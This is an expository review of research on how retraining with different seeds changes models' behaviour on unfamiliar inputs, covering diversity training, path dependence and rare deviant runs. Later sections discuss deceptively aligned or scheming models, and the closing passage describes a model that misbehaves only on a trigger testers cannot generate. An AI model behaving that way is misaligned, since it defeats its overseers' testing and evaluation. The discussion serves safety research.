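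*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, such as making different choices depending on how a question is framed. Across three fine-tuning seeds, bias scores varied somewhat more than scores on a test of general knowledge, but the average bias scores closely followed those of a fully fine-tuned version of the model.

Pretraining seeds can affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs more than fine-tuning seeds do. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which unusual harmful requests safety-trained models refused. The correlation was 0.984 between models that differed only in the seed of their later training, but 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. For one dataset, they repeated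 the comparison at three sizes and found that the correlation between pretraining runs changed little. It was 0.784 with 150 million weights, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with 1 billion.

Differences in social bias between training runs can be hard to distinguish from weaknesses in the tests. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between pretraining seeds on measures of gender bias, but attribute them to small or poorly designed tests. Poor tests are not always the explanation, since pronoun results from MultiBERTs showed a real effect of pretraining.

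### How large the repeated experiments are

Pretraining is expensive, and researchers can afford fewer repetitions with larger models. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 design on 210 billion tokens each, the largest set that van der Wal and colleagues list among earlier work.

| Experiment | Largest model | What the researchers repeated | Runs at that size |
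|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | 410 million weights | Pretraining | 10 |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 billion | Pretraining and safety training | 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 3 billion | Pretraining and reward training | 5 pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times per task |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | Pretraining | 10 |
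| Ginjala and colleagues | 8 billion | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 36 billion | Fine-tuning | 3 |

Most developers of frontier models no longer publish their models' sizes, but Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so Llama 3.1 took about 4,000 times as much as one of Madaan's runs. The evidence that larger models reconverge comes from models even smaller than Madaan's, and from familiar text. Applying it to a frontier model's behaviour in new situations means extrapolating to both much larger models and unfamiliar inputs.

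The experiments with the largest models here, like the BiT experiment, start from a single pretrained copy, so they don't measure the effect of the pretraining seed. That seed mattered more than the later training seed for the reward models and the refusals. But frontier models are trained on far more varied data than the audiobook recordings in the speech experiment, and fewer inputs may be unfamiliar to them. No experiment in the table tests whether the more varied data outweighs the effect of the pretraining seed at frontier scale.

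## Training changed on purpose to widen or narrow the divergence

Researchers can change the training objective to reward models for differing from one another, to look for equally accurate models that training with new seeds doesn't produce.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad train several models at once on the same labelled data. For each training example they add up three terms:

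average prediction loss + λ₁ · average of cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ) + λ₂ · average of ‖gᵢ − proj(gᵢ)‖².

Here gᵢ is the input gradient of model i, which lists how strongly its prediction responds to a small change in each part of the input. The second term averages cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ) over pairs of models. This value is 1 if two models respond to exactly the same changes and 0 if their gradients are perpendicular, so the term pushes the models to use different information. The last term keeps them from differing in useless ways, such as each relying on a different stray pixel, by penalising any part of a gradient that points away from the directions in which natural inputs vary. The researchers estimate these directions from unlabelled examples.

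In the two-weight model with two perfectly correlated cues, the input gradient is (w1, w2). Two ordinary runs that end at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) have a cos² of 0.37 between their gradients. With weight decay, both runs end near (0.5, 0.5), and cos² rises to about 1, its maximum. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) also fit the training data perfectly, but their gradients have a cos² of 0. On the input (1, −1) they predict 1 and −1, so one of them is right whichever cue determines the label.

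Other pairs of weights, such as (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3), also fit the data and have perpendicular gradients, so the penalty alone does not make each model rely on a single cue. Adding a little weight decay would select (1, 0) and (0, 1), because their squared weights have the smallest sum of any such pair.

The method can separate two cues only if the unlabelled examples include inputs in which the cues differ. If the cues were equal in all of these examples as well, natural inputs would vary only along the direction (1, 1). The last term would then pull both gradients towards that direction, so they could not be perpendicular.

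### Cues that ordinary training ignores

Teney and his co-authors tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a garment and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicate the correct label. Each of four test sets keeps one picture informative and randomizes the others. The table gives the accuracy in percent on each test set for three networks: a small network trained in the ordinary way, the best of eight diverse networks after some fine-tuning, and a network trained on data where only that test set's informative picture indicates the label.

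| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Best of eight diverse networks | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| House number | 50.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Garment | about 50 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Vehicle | 50.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the networks trained in the ordinary way had learned only the digit. The diverse networks got close to the best achievable accuracy on every picture, but each figure is the accuracy of whichever network did best on that test set. Someone without labelled test data would not know which network to pick.

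The last row also gives reason to doubt that these networks are equally accurate on ordinary collages. Even when trained directly to recognise the vehicle, this kind of network is right only 69% of the time. A network that used only the vehicle could hardly do much better on held-out collages, while one that used the digit would be right almost every time. The collages show that networks trained in the ordinary way ignore usable cues, but a network that relies on one of the harder cues may fall outside the near-optimal set.

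The tumour images of Camelyon17 are a more realistic case. When Teney and his co-authors retrained only the final classifier in the ordinary way, its accuracy at the fifth hospital was 68.4%, with a deviation of 0.1 points across seeds. When they trained 12 classifiers at a time with the diversity terms, the best of each 12 averaged 81.6%. They picked the best using labels from the fifth hospital, which favours the method, but picking among the ordinary classifiers would have gained almost nothing because they differ so little. Someone who varied only the seed would have concluded that the final classifier hardly affects accuracy at the fifth hospital.

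The gains were smaller on yes-or-no questions about photographs. The best of 16 models reached 71.5% accuracy on questions with unusual answers, compared with 67.3% for ordinary training. Three diverse models often gave the same answer but relied on different regions of the photograph.

*Predicting is not Understanding* concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent. It defines the degree of underspecification as the volume of the largest set of models that fit the data but make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, divided by the volume of the set of all models the architecture allows. Nobody has measured this ratio for a real network. The paper suggests training many diverse models and counting how many fit the data, but leaves validating this measure to later work. The claim that nearly every task is underspecified to some extent is plausible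 but weak, because even a trivial degree of underspecification would satisfy it.

### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

D-BAT, a method from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, works on predictions instead of gradients. It trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs. For a yes-or-no task, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

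−log(p₁(yes) · p₂(no) + p₁(no) · p₂(yes)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. Suppose colour and shape always match the label in training, and the first model uses only colour. On an unlabelled input whose colour indicates "yes" and whose shape indicates "no", p₁(yes) is 1 and the penalty reduces to −log p₂(no). The second model avoids the penalty by answering "no", as shape suggests. Pagliardini and his co-authors prove that in this idealized case the second model relies on shape alone.

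D-BAT was also tested on pictures that paired a digit with a car or truck, where either one perfectly predicted the label in training. On test images where only the vehicle mattered, ordinary training scored 50.0%, with a deviation of 0.0 across runs. D-BAT scored 73.3% when its unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images, but 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. According to the paper, a poor choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell from the training data, the second model can treat them differently without learning another cue.

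Two models can disagree and still use the same cues. If one model copies another's answers on familiar inputs and reverses them on unfamiliar ones, the two always disagree on the unfamiliar inputs but use the same information. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore make the predictions of two models statistically independent on the unlabelled inputs, so that knowing one model's answer gives no information about the other's. They then use a few labelled examples to choose between the two models.

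Their hardest test used photographs of birds. In the training photographs, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The score was accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Combining two independently trained models gave a score of 34.8%. Using labelled examples to pick the better of two such models raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because neither had learned to ignore the background. Their method scored 82.4%.

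These searches don't measure how often ordinary training would produce the models they find. A flexible enough network can match a good model on every familiar input and do almost anything on inputs that never occur in training, so a search that rewards disagreement will usually find models that disagree. The chance that ordinary training produces a particular model depends on its inductive bias, which these methods deliberately oppose. In the experiments with a digit and a vehicle, that bias was so strong that every ordinary run produced a model that ignored the vehicle.

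That bias can also favour a mix of cues. On a simple task with three equally easy features, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models used all three roughly equally, much as weight decay leads to (0.5, 0.5). In both experiments, the data allowed different solutions, but repeated runs of ordinary training produced much the same one.

### Sentence pairs that break a shortcut

Designers who know which shortcut a model uses can add training examples on which that shortcut fails. Min, McCoy and colleagues did this in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) for the BERT models that accepted almost any inference whose words all appeared in the premise. They wanted to know whether BERT lacked the necessary grammar or had learned it in pretraining but not applied it to this task. If BERT had learned the grammar, a few examples of one construction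 should improve its handling of others.

"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (Min et al., 2020) took sentences from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped the subject and object, and labelled the result as not implied by the original. It added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. A set of 405 pairs is only about 0.1% of the training data, but MNLI has just 261 examples in which the second sentence uses only words from the first and isn't implied by it, so the added pairs more than double that number.

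Adding 405 or 1,215 training pairs raised average accuracy on the HANS sentences with exchanged subjects and objects from 19% to 100%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Because the average over 15 runs rounds to 100%, even the worst run must have scored at least 92%. Without the added pairs, runs had ranged from 0% to 66%, so adding them almost eliminated the seed's effect on this construction.

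The gain also extended to constructions that the researchers had not added. The table shows percent accuracy before and after adding 1,215 pairs.

| Construction | Invalid inferences rejected | Valid inferences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 |

For the first three constructions, the models became better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones, though partly by rejecting more of both. This supports the idea that BERT already had some of the relevant grammar. With passives, however, the models rejected 33% of the valid inferences and only 13% of the invalid ones. The two nouns change places in the valid passive inferences, as they do in the added pairs, but keep their order in the invalid ones. The models may therefore have learned, in part,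 to reject any inference in which the nouns change places. That rule can't be the whole explanation, because it would not produce the gain on relative clauses.

Accuracy on all of HANS rose only from 57% to 62%. The models scored 23% on cases where the subsequence shortcut gives the wrong answer and 18% on cases where the constituent shortcut does. Even with 1,215 passive pairs added to the training data, accuracy on invalid passives was 1%. The researchers who built the test and designed the fix could not reliably predict which constructions the models would handle better after seeing an added example.

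Adding a broader range of examples also has limits. In the original HANS study, McCoy and colleagues added examples of all thirty HANS constructions to the training data and tested the models on a separate set of sentences about comparisons. The added examples helped greatly with short sentences but only modestly with long ones. McCoy and colleagues caution that the models may still use the shortcuts in other cases.

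### Coins and cheese in varied positions

CoinRun agents had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin, and the obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They then counted how often each agent reached the end of a new level without collecting the coin. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

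Agents missed the fewest coins when the largest share of training levels had a randomly placed coin, but a share of just 2% already made a large difference. A tiny loss of reward produced this change. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained only with fixed coins collected 59% of randomly placed coins, perhaps many of them only because they were in its path. If 2% of training levels had random coins and such an agent missed 41% of them, it would lose only 0.8% of the available reward.

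How much variation training needs depends on the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them in any part of it. The maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random in a region around the top right corner and varied the region's size between agents. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

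Moving the coin during training determines whether an agent seeks a place or an object, but not which features it uses to recognise the object. The agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line had trained with the goal at random places, so they could not have relied on its location. To determine how agents use colour and shape, a designer would have to anticipate the need to vary those features too.

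The original CoinRun agents all behaved alike, so moving the coin changed the behaviour they shared rather than reducing the variation between seeds.

### Copied sentences that decide a grammatical rule

Added training data can influence which rule a network learns even when the data fits both rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) return to the question-forming task, in which a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, from scratch with 50 seeds for each dataset. Both rules fit every question in the training data, and every network scored 100% on new questions of the same kind. On test sentences where the rules give different results, scores range from 0% for a network that always moves the first auxiliary to 100% for one that always moves the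 main clause's.

As a second task, the networks had to copy statements unchanged. Qin and her co-authors varied only these statements. In some, a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In others, the clause came at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

All 50 seeds failed to learn the main-clause rule when the only statements to copy were end-clause ones, or when there were none. The networks strongly favoured the rule when all the statements were middle-clause ones. The suggested reason is that a network learns to predict each next word, including those in the copied statements. When nothing separates a subject from its verb, the nearest noun is a good enough guide to the verb. A clause between them makes it more efficient to track the sentence's structure, which the network then uses to form questions.

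Mixing the two kinds of statement made the seed matter again. When 10% of the examples had the clause at the end, the networks that settled on a rule split into two groups, one scoring near 100% on the test sentences and the other near 0%. Others never settled. Qin and her co-authors saved each network every 2,000 training steps and measured its instability as

TV = average of |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)| over successive checkpoints,

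where Acc_t is accuracy on the test sentences at checkpoint t. A network that alternated between 20% and 80% would have a TV of 0.6, and one that stayed at 100% would have a TV of 0. Accuracy on ordinary questions remained stable throughout, even in the least stable runs. For those runs, a developer who stopped training slightly earlier could have got a network that behaved differently on the test sentences, with no warning from the ordinary test.

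A second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present, gave similar results. When only 5% of the training sentences had middle clauses, most seeds did worse than chance on one of the two kinds of test sentence. When the share rose to 50%, most seeds succeeded on both. The networks also tended to memorize when the training sentences had few distinct structures, and to learn a general rule when they had many.

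The question examples remained ambiguous in all these datasets, so both rules stayed in the near-optimal set, but the copied statements changed which rule training was likely to reach. A pipeline can therefore meet the definition of underspecification and still produce nearly the same behaviour with every seed, if something else in the data makes training favour one rule. The researchers knew both candidate rules in advance and used an artificial language of 72 words. For ordinary text, nobody has a list of the competing rules or of the sentences that would favour each one.

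### A kidney model without the time of day

A designer can also remove the cue instead of adding data, as D'Amour's group did with the time of day in the kidney-injury model. The version without it was just as accurate on ordinary records, so the near-optimal set must have included models that made no direct use of the hour. Ordinary training did not favor those models. D'Amour and colleagues conclude more broadly that requiring a model to work in a credible way need not reduce its ordinary accuracy. This would not hold for a structural failure, where removing the cue reduces that accuracy by definition.

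But a model without timestamps may still infer some of the same information from the combination of blood tests, since the usual panel differs by the hour. We also can't tell from equal accuracy on ordinary records whether the new model now depends on some other habit of the hospital.

### Averaging several runs

Averaging several runs does not require anyone to identify the shortcut. If runs vary independently, the average of ten has a standard deviation about a third of a single run's, so two such averages will usually be much closer to each other than two single runs. But both averages reflect what the typical run does, which may be wrong.

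Suppose x1 determines the label in the two-weight model, so the correct answer for (1, −1) is 1. The two ordinary runs predict 0.4 and −0.6, which average to −0.1. The squared error of an average prediction can't exceed the average squared error of the individual runs, which is why averaging is usually a safe choice. But it can exceed the squared error of the best run. Here the average prediction has a squared error of 1.21, compared with 0.36 for the better run.

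Majority voting has no such guarantee. If only about a fifth of the BERT runs reject each false inference that swaps subject and object, as their average score suggests, a majority vote would accept all of these inferences and score 0%. That is worse than both the typical run and the best one, which illustrates D'Amour's caution about averaging.

The D-BAT experiments compare an average of two models with a single model, whichever of the two has the better validation score. The table gives percent accuracy on unfamiliar images. Office-Home is a collection of pictures of household and office objects in different styles.

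| Test | Ordinary, single | Ordinary, averaged | D-BAT, single | D-BAT, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 93.1 | 91.9 |

Averaging ordinary models changed accuracy little, except on Office-Home, where it added 1.6 points. Averaging the two D-BAT models lowered accuracy on two of the three tests, as expected if one of them relied on a worse cue. On the collages, Teney and his co-authors report that simply averaging their diverse models failed completely. They did much better by choosing models that worked on unfamiliar data and training a new network on the parts of the image those models used.

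That approach requires labelled examples from the specific unfamiliar source where the classifier will be used. On Camelyon17, the classifier from the diverse set that did best at one new hospital usually did not do best at the other.

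## What diverging runs show about behaviour in novel situations

Three claims about how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the training data do not determine this behaviour. A stronger claim is that the whole pipeline, including the architecture and optimizer, does not determine it either. The strongest is that the behaviour is arbitrary, so someone who knew the pipeline could predict it no better than by guessing.

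### Data, pipeline and chance

Training data almost never determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* treats this as true by definition, because the training objective measures error only on inputs like the training data. The data don't determine behaviour on familiar inputs either. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although the weights it found were usually close to those of the bad networks. Even so, nobody concludes that a network's answers to ordinary test questions are arbitrary.

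Retraining tests the claim about the pipeline, because if a behaviour changes with the seed, the rest of the pipeline did not determine it. Judging whether the behaviour is arbitrary also requires knowing how well an informed person could predict the next run. The table shows this for some of the experiments with two possible outcomes, where a blind guess would be right half the time.

| Behaviour | Best guess about a new run | How often the guess is right |
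|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle | It ignores the vehicle | Nearly always |
| BERT, false inferences from passives | It accepts them | 99% |
| BERT, subject and object exchanged | It accepts them | 81% |
| BERT, false inferences from conjunctions | It accepts them | 55% |
| Maze agents, red line or green line | Either | About 50% |

In the digit-and-vehicle experiment, either cue was enough to fit the training data, yet every ordinary run relied on the same one. Behaviour can therefore be predictable even when the data do not determine it, because inductive bias may do so instead.

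Behaviour can vary between seeds and still be predictable. When subject and object were exchanged, BERT's accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% depending on the seed, but a prediction that a new run would accept the false inference more often than not would usually have been right. Only the choice between the red and green lines is close to random. The three BERT rows come from the same 100 runs, so even a single pipeline can be more predictable in some situations than in others.

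*Predicting is not Understanding* blurs this distinction. It defines the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes and treats it as a sign of "the importance of arbitrary and stochastic factors" in training. But the volumes do not depend on the optimizer. In the two-weight model, adding weight decay makes every run return the same solution without changing the volumes.

### Path dependence

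In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes two ways training might work. If path dependence is high, runs of the same procedure can end in very different models, depending on the course each run takes. If it is low, similar procedures converge on essentially the same simple solution.

Hubinger cites the 100 BERT runs as evidence for high path dependence. Some fine-tunings on the same data generalized alike and others completely differently, so he infers that something in the course of training must have made the difference. His description is accurate about the extremes but leaves out how much the runs had in common. McCoy and colleagues found dramatic variation in only one of the six main categories of HANS. Hubinger also refers to "downstream tasks", but HANS is a stress test of the one task the models had learned.

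His inference also goes beyond what the experiment showed. The runs differed in both starting weights and data order, and the experiment did not separate their effects. A spread across seeds shows that the seed matters, but the cause could be the starting weights alone rather than events during training. In the two-weight model, for example, runs end in different places only because they start in different places.

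Some of Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence has a similar gap. He cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. The probability of finding a given solution was similar for both methods, which suggests that the route taken by gradient descent matters little. But random draws can give different solutions, so if training resembles random sampling, two seeds can still produce quite different models unless one solution has most of the probability.

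Hubinger also mentions networks that fail to learn an arithmetic task for a long time and then converge on an exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, but considers both high and low path dependence plausible and allows for cases in between.

In one of Hubinger's examples, a classifier learns to separate blue examples of one shape from red examples of another, and then has to classify the same shapes with the colours exchanged. According to Hubinger, it goes by colour in every run. That may be true of his example but not more widely, since shape influenced Brown and Young's maze agents more than colour did. A commenter, TurnTrout, attributes image networks' related preference for texture to training on small random crops, which seldom show a whole shape. Hubinger replies that data and inductive bias can't be ranked in this way, because with either one fixed, changing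 the other can produce essentially any algorithm. Agreement across seeds shows that data and inductive bias together determined the behaviour, but not which of them a designer would have to change.

Hebbar and Hubinger are more cautious in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022). They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, and divide it into eight questions. These include how much runs vary across seeds, whether they fall into distinct clusters, whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and whether early interventions last. They suspect the answers are correlated but admit they have no proof, and describe themselves as "mostly agnostic" about whether path dependence is high or low. Their post does not use the BERT result, but one commenter links to it to support the view that path dependence is low for the loss and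 moderate to high for specific behaviours.

Later experiments suggest that how much runs differ from one another and how well a run's middle stage predicts its later behaviour are separate questions. When Qin and her co-authors mixed two kinds of statement in the training data for the question-forming networks, some seeds settled on opposite rules and others never settled at all. For the unsettled networks, neither another run nor an earlier checkpoint reliably predicted behaviour. This does not fit a single scale of path dependence, on which runs at the high end would differ from one another but each would be predictable from its own middle stage. A developer who sees a wide spread across seeds therefore can't assume that a check halfway through training will remain valid.

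RobertKirk, another commenter, doubts that machine learning as a whole can be called path-dependent or not, and suggests asking about each training process separately. Hubinger agrees. The experiments on forming questions support this view, because some types of network learned the same rule in every run on the same ambiguous data and others did not. Kirk also points out that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high path dependence. One clear difference between two runs is enough to show that a process is sensitive to its details, but no finite number of matching outputs can show that two models behave alike on all inputs.

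Comparing runs with different random seeds can also miss outcomes that a small intervention could produce. A commenter on the same post describes a small network trained with a penalty on the size of its weights for about the first 100 steps only. It learned a different boundary between its classes than a network trained without the penalty from the start, and the difference persisted for at least 5,000 steps. The commenter argues that a simple intervention could lead to an outcome that only one random start in 10¹⁵ would reach. An opponent accepts this but would not call it path dependence, since ordinary random starts would almost never produce that outcome.

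The disagreement is partly about what a word means, and the two meanings matter to different people. Someone who wants to know whether repeating the same pipeline would give a similar model needs to compare runs with different seeds. Small differences between those runs don't show whether another laboratory's slightly different pipeline would also give a similar model, which requires evidence from changes to the procedure.

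### Counting possible models

Another argument starts from the number of models that would fit the training data, rather than from differences between training runs. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. As Belrose and Pope quote him, many different goals could lead a schemer to score well, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific ones, so other things being equal, one should expect a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazier" version, in which the possibility only deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it.

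Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so almost all functions that fit the training problems fail elsewhere. If training chose among all the functions that fit with equal probability, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a new problem right. Real networks generalize on this task, so training must favour some functions over others.

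The addition problems and the deliberately bad networks involve new data similar to the training data. Comparing separate training runs extends the point to unfamiliar data. If training were equally likely to produce any function, two image classifiers with 1,000 possible labels would agree on about 0.1% of unfamiliar images. Two ResNet-50 runs agreed on about 49% of ObjectNet images.

This refutes one way of counting, but there are others. Replies to Belrose and Pope point out that simple functions correspond to more weight settings than complicated functions do. Counting weight settings instead of functions therefore predicts that networks will generalize, but may still predict that most of the goals they could learn are unwanted.

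In a later exchange under the post, one participant notes that placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of CoinRun levels largely corrected the agents' behaviour, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. The other replies that unwanted generalizations still far outnumber wanted ones, even when simpler ones are given more weight. The CoinRun result doesn't settle this. It shows that training produced a simple rule rather than a strange one, but the designers were choosing between two simple goals that a test could easily tell apart.

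*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. This probability is undefined until someone specifies how the chord is picked. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole area inside the circle.

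In the comments, the post's author notes, as a biological comparison, that only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs. The author still regards counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

A training pipeline selects one neural network from the many that would fit the training data equally well, and each retraining run gives a sample of what it selects. Researchers who can repeat a pipeline can therefore measure how often trained models behave a certain way, instead of counting the possible models that would. This works only for behaviour that a test can recognise. None of the retraining experiments tested for scheming, so they support neither Carlsmith's concern about it nor Belrose and Pope's estimate that its probability is perhaps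 0.1% or less. Belrose and Pope also leave open which patterns in the training data will prevail in different unfamiliar situations.

### Agreement and correctness

When runs agree, it is tempting to conclude that they are right. Suppose a share q of runs answers a yes-or-no question correctly. A random run is then wrong with probability 1 − q, and two random runs disagree with probability

2q(1 − q).

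The rate of disagreement is 18% whether most runs are right (q = 0.9) or most are wrong (q = 0.1).

Two runs' average error rate must be at least half their rate of disagreement, but it can be far higher. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, which implies an average error of at least 25%, but the actual figure was 74%. For false inferences from passives, two BERT runs could disagree on at most about 2% of pairs, which would imply a minimum error of only about 1%, but the actual figure was 99%.

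On familiar data, disagreement between runs can be a much better guide to their error rate. Two fully trained CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on about as many images as a typical one misclassified. A team that trusted this relationship because it held on its ordinary test would badly underestimate the error rate on inputs where all the runs follow the same shortcut.

Deceptive alignment, the main subject of Hubinger's talk, is an extreme case. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger argues that training would tend to produce such models whether path dependence is high or low. If it is high, turning a model's existing goals into long-term ones may be easier than giving it exactly the intended goal. If it is low, training may favour the model with the simplest goal, and almost any simple long-term goal would be enough to motivate deception.

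Kirk questions both arguments, asking whether it is easy to make goals long-term and whether a deceptive model would be simpler, since it too has to represent what its designers want. Retraining can't settle the dispute, because if every run produced a deceptive model, the models would all behave well on any test they could recognise as a test, even if their goals differed.

But agreement between runs still helps identify what controls a behaviour. If 100 seeds give the same answer, the cause is something the runs share, such as the data, the architecture or the pretrained network, all of which a designer can change. A shared failure is also easier to study, because any run will show it. When a failure appears only with some seeds, a developer who changes the pipeline and retrains once can't tell whether the change fixed the failure or the new seed happened to avoid it.

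### What a spread across seeds measures

The spread across seeds can understate how differently networks that pass the designer's tests can behave. On Camelyon17, deliberately varied training produced classifiers that were 13 points more accurate at the unfamiliar hospital than those from ordinary retraining. Repeating only the last stage of training also misses the effect of the pretraining seed, which mattered more than the later seed in the refusal experiments.

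The published spreads can also exaggerate how much runs differ on unfamiliar inputs in general, because tests such as HANS and the moved coin target known ambiguities. Realistic shifts that nobody designed around a particular shortcut may produce less variation. On average across most of the WILDS datasets, runs varied only slightly more on shifted data than on familiar data. However, tests for known ambiguities can't reveal the ones that nobody has thought of.

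Some differences between runs may not reflect different rules. McCoy and colleagues found eight MNLI pairs that exactly half of the 100 BERT runs got right. They suggest that these pairs lie close to a boundary that is much the same in every run, so a tiny shift in the boundary changes the answer. The exchanged sentences are different because a run's tendency to accept or reject them held across a thousand examples.

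Many of the widest differences between runs are differences in competence. On pixelated photographs, tumour images from a new hospital and recordings by volunteers, the weaker runs do the same task worse rather than pursue a different goal. The maze agents are the clearest case in which the random seed changes which goal an agent competently pursues. The differences in grammatical rules and in reward models' preferences are looser parallels. Only part of the retraining literature is therefore evidence about the goals of future systems, and much of that part comes from small networks and artificial tasks.

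### Rare outcomes

Averages and standard deviations say little about the rare run that behaves unlike all the others. Suppose a share p of runs would be deviant in some way that a test can recognise. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Runs, none of them deviant | 95% upper bound on the share of deviant runs |
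|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even 100 well-behaved runs are therefore compatible with one run in 34 being deviant. The experiments with the largest language models had three runs each, too few to reveal much about rare outcomes. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. The 100 BERT models came from a single pretrained network, so they count as one run for deviance that arises in pretraining, and the upper bound on its frequency is 95%.

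Even when a deviant agent appears, the frequency of such agents is still very uncertain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent in 512 that preferred a white gem to a yellow line, which gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate of about 0.005% to 1.1%. If the rate were exactly 1 in 512, researchers would need about 1,530 more runs to have a 95% chance of seeing another such agent.

Even this interval doesn't adequately account for the fact that the researchers found the agent by searching for anything unusual. Suppose there were 100 possible quirks, each occurring independently in one run in 5,000. About ten of them would turn up at least once among 512 runs, and most of those would appear to have a rate of 1 in 512, about ten times the true rate.

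In the same example, about 2% of runs would have at least one of the 100 quirks, even though each quirk would be very rare. A developer worried about one specific failure therefore needs a different estimate from one worried about any serious surprise, and the 512 agents allow only rough estimates of either.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether frontier models might have similar outliers, and how anyone would know. They consider it infeasible to train these models enough times to find out. They also warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not apply after retraining with another seed.

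### Testing the model that exists

A developer who trains one large model can test that model directly, since its weights are fixed once training ends, and does not need to know how often the training pipeline would produce a deviant. The same formula applies, with test inputs in place of runs. If the model handles 3,000 independently chosen inputs without a failure, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Getting the same bound on the share of deviant runs would take 3,000 training runs.

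Evidence from models trained with other seeds is most useful for choosing what to test. If several small models disagree about some kind of input, the training data probably don't determine how a model will handle it, and the large model needs extra testing on such inputs. Agreement among the small models is no reason to skip a test, because they may share a mistake or the large model may differ from all of them.

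Direct testing bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of input that the developer sampled. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses, which may be acceptable if each failure mislabels a photograph but not if it causes irreversible damage.

Testers may also be unable to produce some inputs. When a commenter asked why developers couldn't expose a deceptive model by testing it on other data, Hubinger replied that recognising an input can be much easier than generating it. He cited Paul Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. No known computer can find the primes, but checking a proposed pair takes a single multiplication. A model that misbehaved only when shown the correct primes would pass every test that today's developers could run.

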